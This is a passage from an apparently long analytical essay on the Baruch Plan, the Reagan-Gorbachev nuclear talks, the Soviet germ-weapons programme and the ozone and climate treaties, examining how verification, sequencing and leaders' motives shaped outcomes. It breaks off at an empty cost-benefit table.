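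Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that the delegates received Baruch's speech warmly but then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Acheson and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, objected more persuasively that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it whether or not the Security Council agreed. Baruch was therefore demanding a large concession that would add little to anyone's safety.

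Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. The veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. (A government that cheated would thus have had to prosecute itself.)

That autumn the Soviet position on inspection softened a little. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any kind of verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The historian David Holloway draws on Stalin's cables for this account in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, but he does not take the shift as evidence that Stalin expected or wanted an agreement. Stalin also wanted to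 stop the Americans from gaining politically from their monopoly, so he needed an alternative that sounded reasonable.

On 31 December 1946 the Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a refusal, since the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. Talks continued into 1948, but the plan was "a dead letter by early 1947", according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which surprised most American planners. Ten years later the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

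### Who gives up what first

Both governments said that they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but they disagreed about the order of the steps. This is the sequencing problem in disarmament: whoever gives something up first is exposed until the other side follows. Under the American proposals, the main steps would have gone roughly like this:

| Step | Soviet Union gives up | United States gives up | Position if the plan collapses here |
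|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Very little | Some secret theory | The Americans have all the bombs, and a Soviet programme may be up to a year faster |
| Survey of uranium | Secrecy about its mines and resources | Little, since its bombs and plants stay where they are | The Americans have all the bombs and know more about where to aim them |
| Authority takes over plants | Its own bomb programme | Its plants and industrial know-how | The Americans still have bombs, and either side can seize the plants on its territory |
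| Disposal of bombs | Nothing more | Its bombs | Neither side has bombs, but the Americans have more experience of making them |

Zaidi and Dafoe describe the second step as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted about Soviet resources and then withdrawn with little harm to itself. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 forum post that applies the case to artificial intelligence, says the Soviets were to accept intrusive inspections in return for a "pinky promise" of later American disarmament.

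But Gromyko's plan also required the Americans to rely on a promise. They would have destroyed their bombs before anyone knew whether inspectors could find a secret Soviet programme. They could have rebuilt the bombs, since they would still have had the scientists and the know-how, but this would have taken time. Meanwhile, the Soviet army would have remained in eastern Europe as American forces went home.

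In the earlier example, the homeowner could solve the problem simply by paying the builder in stages. Exchanging concessions in stages would have been difficult here. The United States had only about seven bombs in early 1946, so hiding even two or three would have mattered a great deal. The Soviets had largely information to offer, and they could not take it back if the Americans broke the agreement.

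Barnard and colleagues knew that the order of the steps might decide whether countries accepted the plan, but they left it to the negotiators because they thought it did not affect whether the finished system would work. They also assured American readers that the United States would be in "a favorable position" if the plan broke down during the transition. It was sensible to tell Congress this, but it also gave the Soviets a strong reason to refuse the plan.

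How much trust each side needed also depended on what it expected to happen without an agreement. Suppose a leader values a working plan at 10 and being cheated partway through at 0. If she expects her country to stay far ahead in an arms race, she might value the race at 7, so she should join the plan only if she thinks the other side is at least 70 per cent likely to comply. If she expects her rival to catch up soon, she might value the race at only 4, so 40 per cent is enough.

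Groves usually told officials that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. In September 1944 the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union took five. If Truman had believed Bush and Conant, he would have had more reason to risk an agreement, even without caring more about foreigners. He would also have had more reason to attack before the American monopoly ended.

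### Inspectors in a closed country

Even a Soviet leader who intended to keep the agreement would have had reasons to fear inspection. Foreigners would have searched the country for uranium and managed plants there. In a system that relied mainly on inspection, they would also have questioned people of every rank and kept track of scientists and perhaps students. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. Such openness could also have threatened the Stalin government's hold on power.

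Inspectors would also have produced something close to a list of Soviet targets. American planners knew so little about Soviet facilities that they had great difficulty choosing what to bomb. Generals such as Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz favoured using force to keep the Soviets from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the United States would attack Soviet atomic facilities if Moscow did not accept the Baruch Plan. Wallace had seen the problem in 1946, when he said that the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

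Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without the Soviets seeing it as a threat to their existence. An impartial Authority might have eased this fear, but Skobel'tsyn expected any such body to be American in practice.

Spying made trust harder on both sides. Klaus Fuchs, a scientist from the British team, passed information from the American bomb project to the Soviet Union. News of a Soviet spy ring came out in February 1946, while the consultants were at work, and greatly reduced American support for international control. Historians disagree about how much the spying changed policy.

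It also showed what Bohr's free exchange of science might have meant to Stalin, who saw such exchanges as a way to extract American knowledge. Soviet intelligence had approached Bohr himself in 1945. The secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, sent Stalin a report on the meeting, which the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) examines. When the Americans published an official account of how they had made the bomb, the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian.

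In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb. An agreement would therefore have had to stop a secret project already under way, and the Americans would have needed to be sure it had stopped.

### With other people in charge

Baruch is the easiest person to blame for the plan's failure, and historians disagree about how sincere he was. Shane Maddock's *Nuclear Apartheid* presents the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study of why the plan failed, calls it "an early, serious attempt" at control.

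The Acheson-Lilienthal report would probably have failed even without Baruch. In its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* concentrated on the stages, objecting that the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had also set no date for stopping, and it too had made control of uranium the Authority's first job. Dropping Baruch's demand about the veto would not have settled the dispute over American bomb-making. It might also have lost the plan support in Congress, which Truman had chosen Baruch to secure.

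The Americans soon had a different delegate, Frederick Osborn, and he made no breakthrough, although relations with the Soviet Union were getting worse anyway. In November 1948, the Soviet Union still held that quotas on atomic production were useless without a ban on the weapons, according to a draft directive in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

Roosevelt might have handled the Soviets differently from Truman, but he had heard Bohr's case for international control and done nothing about it. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko think Truman was at first more inclined to cooperate with the Soviet Union than Roosevelt had been at the end of his life. International control would have had a better chance if Roosevelt had taken Bohr's advice in 1944. Nobody had any bombs to give up then, so the worst part of the sequencing problem did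 not yet exist. Even so, the Americans had a long lead, and Stalin would have had to believe they would not use it.

Removing Stalin might have changed more. The historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. About forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. According to Holloway's Wilson Center essay, Gromyko added that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up his.

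Gromyko's two remarks suggest different reasons why Stalin wanted a bomb, and Stalin may well have had both. If he wanted one whatever the Americans did, a successor with other aims might have accepted a deal. But if he wanted one because he expected Truman to keep the American bombs, a kinder successor with the same expectation would probably have built one too.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that better-informed and better-organised policymaking would probably not have saved it. They think only radically different circumstances might have, such as a Soviet Union content with junior status or two sides equal in both nuclear and conventional power. The two countries were far more evenly matched by the time Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated nuclear cuts. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that this is a single case and historians know much less about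 the Soviet side, so their pessimism about Moscow is less certain than their account of Washington.

### How much better motives could have done

Bohr, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal wanted international control, but the people with the power to deliver it wanted it less. Baruch preferred no deal to a compromise, because he expected the United States to dominate in atomic weapons for decades. Truman lost interest by mid-1946, once he decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. Stalin seems not to have been very afraid of the bomb or an arms race. Neither government made the sacrifice of pausing its own programme during the talks.

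These motives were probably enough to defeat the plan, but so were the problems of verification and sequence, so the failure cannot be divided into shares. Two leaders who cared equally about both peoples, and knew this about each other, might have accepted the risks of going first. It is more realistic to hope for leaders who care deeply about their own people and sincerely prefer a world without atomic bombs. An American leader of this kind would still have worried about a hidden Soviet programme, and a Soviet leader about giving a list of targets to a country that had bombs. For them, verification and sequence would have remained the larger obstacles.

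The well-meaning people involved reached much the same conclusion as the others. By the middle of 1947, many strong supporters of international control had decided that nobody could trust or negotiate with the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer, who had helped write the original plan, went to see Osborn to ask that the United States withdraw from the talks.

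## Reagan, Gorbachev and nuclear disarmament

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986, forty years after the Baruch Plan. Almost all of them were American or Soviet. Today there are about 12,000. The decline began under Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. This episode is the strongest support in nuclear diplomacy for the idea that a change of leader can matter.

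This case is also unusually informative, because for several years only one side changed its leader. Reagan became president in January 1981 and faced three ageing Soviet leaders who each died in office. In November 1983 the Soviet Union walked out of talks on missiles in Europe. Gorbachev took over in March 1985. He was 54, the youngest member of the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee) by five years. That November he and Reagan met in Geneva and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Two years later they signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles.

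### Reykjavik

The two men met again in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. American officials expected very little. *The Reykjavik File*, a guide to the declassified records (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), reports that the State Department hoped at best for a compromise on ballistic missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400. But Gorbachev had told his staff to prepare a position with "breakthrough potential", and had said several times that his ultimate goal was to eliminate all nuclear weapons.

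By the final session, the written proposals were close:

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First five years | Halve long-range nuclear arms | Halve long-range nuclear arms |
| Next five years | Eliminate all ballistic missiles | Eliminate all long-range nuclear arms, including bombers |
| Missile defence during the ten years | Any testing that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allows | No testing of space-based parts outside laboratories |
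| After ten years | Either side may deploy defences | The two sides negotiate about what to do next |

The US State Department's *Cold War* (1986), a memorandum of the session declassified in 2000, is the best record of what followed. The two sides took only a few minutes to settle their disagreement about which weapons to abolish. Reagan said eliminating all nuclear weapons would be fine with him, Gorbachev said they could do it, and George Shultz, the secretary of state, said, "Let's do it."

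(Washington afterwards described its offer as covering ballistic missiles only. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Dispute Reagan’s Iceland Position*, the Soviet diplomat Alexander Bessmertnykh insisted that Reagan had agreed to more. The memorandum largely supports him.)

They then failed to agree about the word "laboratory", because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to laboratories. Reagan had started this programme in 1983 to develop ways of shooting down missiles, partly from space. He had promised Americans not to give it up, and he pointed out that researchers eventually have to test their work outdoors. Gorbachev said he would sign in two minutes if Reagan agreed to ban testing in space.

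Each leader explained that his own side would not let him give way. Reagan said right-wing journalists were already "kicking his brains out", and asked Gorbachev to accept the American wording as a favour. Gorbachev replied that he would have understood a request to buy grain from struggling American farmers, but that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he accepted this one. The meeting ended without an agreement.

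### Why missile defence divided them

Reagan saw SDI as insurance against a madman who might blackmail everyone with a few missiles after the superpowers had destroyed theirs. He compared the programme to keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons, so often that Gorbachev complained of hearing it for the tenth time. Reagan also offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev found the offer hard to believe because the United States would not even share its milking machines.

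To Gorbachev, SDI looked like preparation for an attack, because a shield too weak to stop a full Soviet attack could still stop most of the retaliation after an American first strike. Suppose that the Soviet Union has 10,000 warheads and the shield can stop 900. If the Soviets attack first with all of them, 9,100 get through. But if the Americans strike first and destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet warheads, only 1,000 remain for retaliation, and the shield stops all but 100 of those.

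Disarmament makes such a shield more important. If the Soviet Union cut its force to 1,000 warheads, the same shield would stop most of them even without a first strike. If both sides cut to zero, it would stop an attack by anyone who had secretly kept a few hundred. So with fewer weapons, the shield would be better insurance for Reagan but also a greater danger to Gorbachev.

Reagan reasonably answered that nobody would deploy a shield for ten years, and by then there would be no missiles left for it to stop. This would work if everyone kept to the schedule. But if the agreement collapsed after seven years, the United States would have a partly tested shield and the Soviet Union would have far fewer missiles. This was the same sequencing problem as in 1946. During the overnight negotiations, the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told the Americans that their offer required "an exceptional level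 of trust" and that his side could not accept it.

Mistaken beliefs about the other side made trust harder. Reagan said on the radio in 1985 that the Soviets might have an advanced defence in space by the end of the century. In February 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a test site that Washington suspected of housing weapons for such a defence. The journalist David Hoffman recounts in his talk *The Dead Hand* (2011) that hardliners objected because the lasers there were outdated and the Americans would not believe what they saw. The party leadership rejected the proposal. Velikhov took a group of Americans to the site in 1989, and one of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, called it "sort of a relic". By hiding its weakness, the Soviet Union had helped to justify SDI, Reagan's missile defence programme.

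Gorbachev also had less to fear from SDI than he claimed at Reykjavik. His scientists had told him that if a shield ever worked, decoys and extra warheads could defeat it cheaply. By 30 October he was ready to allow testing in the air and on the ground, but not in space. Andrei Gromyko, who gave the Soviet reply to the Baruch Plan in 1946 and was still in the Politburo, considered this a serious concession.

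Savranskaya and Blanton think Gorbachev's concession came too late. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, was about to damage Reagan and force out some of his closest aides. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were warning that a world without ballistic missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces. A directive Reagan signed on 3 November left out his offer to abolish all nuclear weapons. Even if Gorbachev had made the concession in Reykjavik, the American government might not have carried out what its president had agreed to.

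### The missiles they did destroy

In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a deal on medium-range missiles conditional on SDI. On 8 December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

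At Reykjavik, Reagan suggested that each side keep 100 medium-range warheads in Europe and 100 elsewhere, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the second session. The later decision to keep none made cheating easier to recognise, because even one missile would break the treaty. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have made cheating easier to recognise in much the same way.

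The Soviet Union had resisted on-site inspection for decades, and earlier nuclear treaties had relied mainly on satellites and other distant methods. *Reykjavík Summit* calls Gorbachev's acceptance of on-site inspection a significant step forward. By his own account, he had told Reagan that the Soviet Union would become stricter about verification once real disarmament began. American inspectors went to live outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and Soviet inspectors lived outside a plant in Utah.

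Gorbachev was more open than Stalin, who would hardly have allowed inspections, but inspections also revealed less under Gorbachev. By 1987 satellites had been photographing both countries for more than twenty years, so inspections no longer risked giving the Americans a list of targets, as they had in 1946.

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear weapons without a treaty. Hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August and failed. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons on land, such as artillery shells, and take others off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked Gorbachev to do the same, and eight days later Gorbachev agreed to similar steps. Thousands of weapons left service. By comparison, the START I treaty on long-range weapons, which the two leaders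 had signed in July, had taken nine years to negotiate.

Going first was easy for Bush because he had little use left for these weapons. Many could reach only eastern Germany and its neighbours, and the Soviet army was leaving. He also worried about who might get hold of the Soviet ones if the country fell apart. When a weapon is a burden to its owner, giving it up first involves little risk, so the problem of who goes first almost disappears. The arrangement's weakness was its lack of inspections. Thirty-five years later, an American official was still citing Russia's short-range weapons as a reason for rejecting existing limits on long-range ones, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

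### Conviction or economic decline

Many people doubt that Gorbachev's wishes had much to do with disarmament. The Soviet Union spent a far larger share of its income on defence than the United States did, and the price of oil, its main export, roughly halved in 1986. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that economic decline left Soviet leaders with few attractive alternatives to retreat, and that many conservatives in Moscow saw this too.

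Archie Brown, an Oxford scholar of Soviet politics, disagrees in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996). He argues that the Soviet Union could have muddled along for years, that no other member of the Politburo would have done what Gorbachev did, and that his reforms were more a cause of the final crisis than a result of it.

Hoffman recounts in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that, months after Gorbachev took office, missile designers brought him a plan for a Soviet version of SDI that would have cost billions of roubles. Another plan from the period would have put 38 warheads on a single missile. Gorbachev did not build the space system. Hoffman uses this to dispute the popular claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union, but suggests that it might have if Brezhnev had still been in charge and had built a response.

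This supports Brown's argument, but the reason Gorbachev gave supports Brooks and Wohlforth's. In early 1986 he said, "We should do everything not to impoverish our country further through defense spending."

Economic decline explains Gorbachev's refusal to start an expensive new arms race better than it explains his other concessions. A leader who only wanted to save money could have turned down the space plan and kept the missiles he had already paid for. He would not have needed to destroy twice as many missiles as the Americans did or invite inspectors to live at a factory gate. North Korea is much poorer than the Soviet Union was, yet its leaders have kept their nuclear weapons. Decline gave Gorbachev a reason to want a deal, and his own views helped determine what kind of deal he would accept.

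Some American negotiators thought Gorbachev was not sincere at all. In the US Army Corps of Engineers oral history *Edward L. Rowny*, Rowny says that Gorbachev's public plan of January 1986 to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 was obviously propaganda. That suspicion was fair at the time, but it is harder to hold now that the records show Gorbachev pressing the same goal on his own advisers in private.

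If Gorbachev was a better leader, it was only partly because he cared more about foreigners. Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* quotes Hoffman as saying that he "did not set out to change the world, but rather to save his country". Concern for one's own people can make an arms race worse, but Gorbachev believed this one was hurting his. He also saw the other side's fears more accurately. Before Reykjavik, he told the Politburo that the talks would fail unless its position respected American security interests. He did not have to like Reagan to do this. Two days after the summit, he told the Politburo that Reagan had shown "a caveman outlook".

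Reagan's part is easy to underrate because he was also in office before the breakthrough. He wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons, and a president with a weaker anti-communist record might have had more trouble getting the INF Treaty through the Senate, which approved it by 93 votes to 5.

Gorbachev's influence fits the statistical finding that individual autocrats matter more than democratic leaders. But his example is little help to anyone who hopes to choose better leaders in advance. William Casey, the CIA director, judged the new Soviet leader to be neither a reformer nor a liberaliser.

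### The germ weapons he did not stop

While Gorbachev was negotiating over missiles, Soviet scientists were making anthrax by the ton. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and at about the same time started a large new weapons programme that used genetic engineering. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. One factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced 300 tons of anthrax within eight months of an order from Moscow.

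The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of breaking it could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Richard Nixon, who had ended the American programme in 1969, had little faith in the convention and privately called it "that jackass treaty" the day after he signed it.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in the Soviet biological weapons system, defected to Britain and described the system. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents Kremlin papers showing that in January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging a little information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said, and the foreign ministry withdrew the idea within a week.

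In May the British and American ambassadors formally protested. Ken Alibek, then deputy head of Biopreparat, brought a draft reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. According to slides from CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, nevertheless assured the Americans that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

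Historians do not know how much Gorbachev knew about the programme, when he knew it, or what role he played before May 1990. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that documents from the time on the weapons programme itself remain classified, and that even senior Biopreparat staff lacked the clearance to learn about decisions at the top. The papers Hoffman obtained, which come from a party official's private collection, show that Gorbachev received a letter about the programme on 15 May 1990, the day after the protest, and that the letter was misleading.

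Two pieces of testimony suggest that Gorbachev knew something before then. His closest aide told Hoffman that the military had promised Gorbachev it would shut the programme down but did not. If so, Gorbachev knew the programme existed, but the aide had an obvious reason to blame the generals. Alibek says in Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that in 1986 or 1987 "the government" asked whether Biopreparat could open some of its sites without revealing their purpose, but he does not say the request came from Gorbachev.

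After May 1990 Gorbachev could not claim complete ignorance, but he still avoided the subject. He told Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, that there seemed to be facilities in this field, "but not quite in this direction". When James Baker, the American secretary of state, raised the matter in March 1991, Gorbachev asked whether it might all be fantasy.

Hoffman lists several possible reasons for Gorbachev's failure to act. Gorbachev was losing power after 1989 and may not have dared to confront the people who ran the programme. He may have feared for his reputation as an honest reformer. Officials had also told him that the Americans still had a programme. Alibek believed this too, until he visited the abandoned American sites in 1991. He says a general had threatened to dismiss members of the group who found no evidence of a programme.

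Gorbachev achieved much less on germ weapons than on missiles, which may also be because neither economic pressure nor inspection reinforced his convictions. In July 1989 the head of Biopreparat told a Politburo commission that germ weapons were the poor man's atom bomb, and that one dollar spent on them did the work of 800 spent on nuclear arms. Cutting them would therefore have saved relatively little, and the treaty banning them gave outsiders no way to check compliance.

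Pressure from abroad seems to have done more. Alibek says the programme's dismantling began with the American and British protests, though he also believes the Soviet Union had already destroyed its stockpile in the late 1980s. Inspectors might have helped both the Americans and Gorbachev, whose own officials were lying to him.

His successor in Moscow, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to stop. But by January 1993, The Spectator (1993) was reporting signs that people were disobeying the order. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials again claimed that the programme had been purely defensive.

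### After the leaders left

The INF Treaty lasted more than thirty years, but its inspections ended in 2001. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and no inspectors remained who might have settled the question. Both governments also disliked limits that did not apply to China. The United States withdrew in August 2019. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

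New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Donald Trump ignored the offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

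The new leaders made these choices, but they also faced a problem that Reagan and Gorbachev did not. China has gone from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, and may have 1,000 by 2030. Trump wants China in any new treaty, China refuses because its arsenal is still much smaller, and Russia says that Britain and France should be included too. A leader with Reagan's hopes would now have to persuade at least two other governments, and perhaps four, instead of one.

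The Kremlin said in February that Russia and the United States both saw the need to start arms control talks quickly. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that there was no dialogue. In late September, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

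The cuts have lasted better than the rules. A government can stop admitting inspectors in a day, but rebuilding the dismantled weapons would take years and a great deal of money, so the United States and Russia still have only about 4,000 warheads each.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and repeated the sentence from Geneva about nuclear war. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the original with helping to prepare the way for the treaties of 1987 and 1991, so the new version may yet lead to something. But the leaders set no date for their promised dialogue on nuclear risks and announced no arms control talks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Trump said of nuclear weapons that it was not easy to "give them up", and Putin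 said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

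## The ozone treaty and the climate treaties

In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Ten years later, many of the same governments met in Kyoto and agreed to limit greenhouse gases. The world has since almost stopped making the ozone-destroying chemicals, but its greenhouse gas emissions have kept rising.

Ozone depletion and climate change both come from long-lived gases that spread through the whole atmosphere, so a country that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with every other country. Climate change is a real but milder version of the extreme warming that Bostrom imagined as a type-2b vulnerability. Some of the same leaders dealt with both problems, so comparing the treaties helps show how much the outcomes depended on leaders' goodwill and how much on what each treaty offered them.

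### From spray cans to Montreal

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift upwards and destroy this ozone. Americans used nearly half the world's CFCs at the time. Giving up aerosol sprays was a small sacrifice because few people depended on them. According to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007), Americans soon cut their demand for the sprays by more than half, and in 1978 their government banned CFCs in most of them.

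European governments refused to follow. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its ministers listened to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. DuPont, the American company that made the most CFCs, had called the theory "purely speculative".

In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957. The next year DuPont, which was making progress on substitutes, endorsed an international freeze on CFC emissions. Sunstein is not sure why, but CFCs were not very profitable, the company cared about its reputation, and it could hope to sell the substitutes abroad if other countries had to give up CFCs too. European officials suspected that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret.

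The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and gave poorer countries ten more years before they had to start cutting. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs, and the rich ones agreed to pay the poorer ones' costs through a fund. India and China, which had complained that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 per cent of the world's CFCs, both joined within two years of the fund's creation. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the treaty.

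The ozone layer is recovering slowly, because some CFCs last for a century. The Antarctic hole of 2025 was one of the smallest since the early 1990s, and scientists expect ozone there to return to its 1980 level in about 2066. The treaty has survived at least one serious case of cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell. Scientists could detect this breach without entering a Chinese factory, whereas the designers of the 1946 atomic plan saw no way to detect a secret Soviet bomb programme from outside the country.

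### How a trade ban changed the choice

The Montreal Protocol bans trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. The economist Scott Barrett considers this ban the main incentive for countries to join the treaty and comply with it.

Suppose that each of eleven countries loses a net 3 by giving up CFCs and brings each of the others a benefit of 1. If all eleven give them up, each gains 10 from the others and ends up 7 better off. But the countries face an eleven-player prisoner's dilemma, because each would do better still by continuing to use CFCs while the others gave them up. It would avoid losing the 3 and still gain the 10.

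Now suppose trade with each partner is worth 1, and members and outsiders each trade only among themselves. The table leaves out the benefit of other countries' cuts, which a country receives whether or not it joins.

| Other countries that have joined | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 10 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 7 | 0 |

A completely selfish country will join once seven others have, but no country wants to be first. The trade ban has turned the dilemma into an assurance game with a tipping point, and the remaining difficulty is reaching that point.

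The negotiators' solution was to have the treaty take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC use, had ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, cite evidence from Wagner (2015) that early ratifications caused other countries to ratify.

A threat to stop trading usually hurts the country that makes it, so others may not believe it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains why the ozone treaty's threat was credible. If members had kept trading with outsiders, CFC production could have moved abroad, and the members would have given up an industry without protecting the ozone layer. They therefore had their own reasons to carry out the threat, though they never needed to.

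Sunstein argues that ozone was never a prisoner's dilemma for the United States, because it would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. This is compatible with Barrett's account if countries stood to gain different amounts. The skin cancer caused by ozone loss mainly threatens light-skinned people, and many poorer countries were just beginning to buy refrigerators, which used CFCs. The trade ban and the fund mattered most to governments that had less to gain from acting alone.

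### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012. The United States was to cut its emissions by 7 per cent, the European Union by 8 and Japan by 6. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets.

Some of the promises required less than they appeared to. Russia agreed not to exceed its 1990 emissions after its economic collapse had already cut them by 30 per cent, and it could sell its unused permits. Germany's emissions had fallen by 10 per cent, largely because industry in the former East Germany had shut down. The United States would have had to make the most expensive cuts, and it never ratified the treaty.

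The treaty could still take effect without the Americans. Barrett explained in 1998 that it needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrial countries to account for 55 per cent of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions. It met that threshold when Russia joined, and took effect in 2005. The treaty had no effective penalty for missing a target. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could refuse to join the next agreement unless it got a limit generous enough to cancel the penalty. Canada, whose emissions in 2005 were about 30 percentage points above its target, later withdrew.

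Barrett contrasts this with the rules of the World Trade Organization. In 2002 President George W. Bush, who had rejected Kyoto the year before, put tariffs on imported steel. The organisation ruled against him, and the European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on goods such as Florida oranges, to begin less than a year before an election that Florida might decide. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in response to this pressure, which did not depend on his caring more about European steelworkers.

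Sunstein expected most European countries to miss their Kyoto targets. All the countries that stayed in the treaty formally met their targets, though nine had to use credits for cuts made elsewhere. The treaty's larger failure was that it required only small cuts, and from only a few countries.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 took almost the opposite approach. Each member sets its own target, reports its progress and is supposed to strengthen its target every five years. Together, the members aim to keep warming well below 2 °C. The agreement is easy to join because it has no penalty for missing a target or choosing a weak one. In *The Paris Agreement*, Barrett (2016) describes a laboratory game that imitated this system. Reviewing the players' pledges increased the amounts they promised but not the amounts they gave.

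Only Iran, Libya and Yemen have never ratified the Paris Agreement. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, when its government also announced that it would leave the underlying 1992 climate convention. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025, up from about 23 billion in 1990.

### What the treaties were worth to Americans

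Sunstein tabulates prominent analysts' estimates of each treaty's costs and benefits to the United States, in billions of dollars. The ozone figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the Kyoto figures draw on work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
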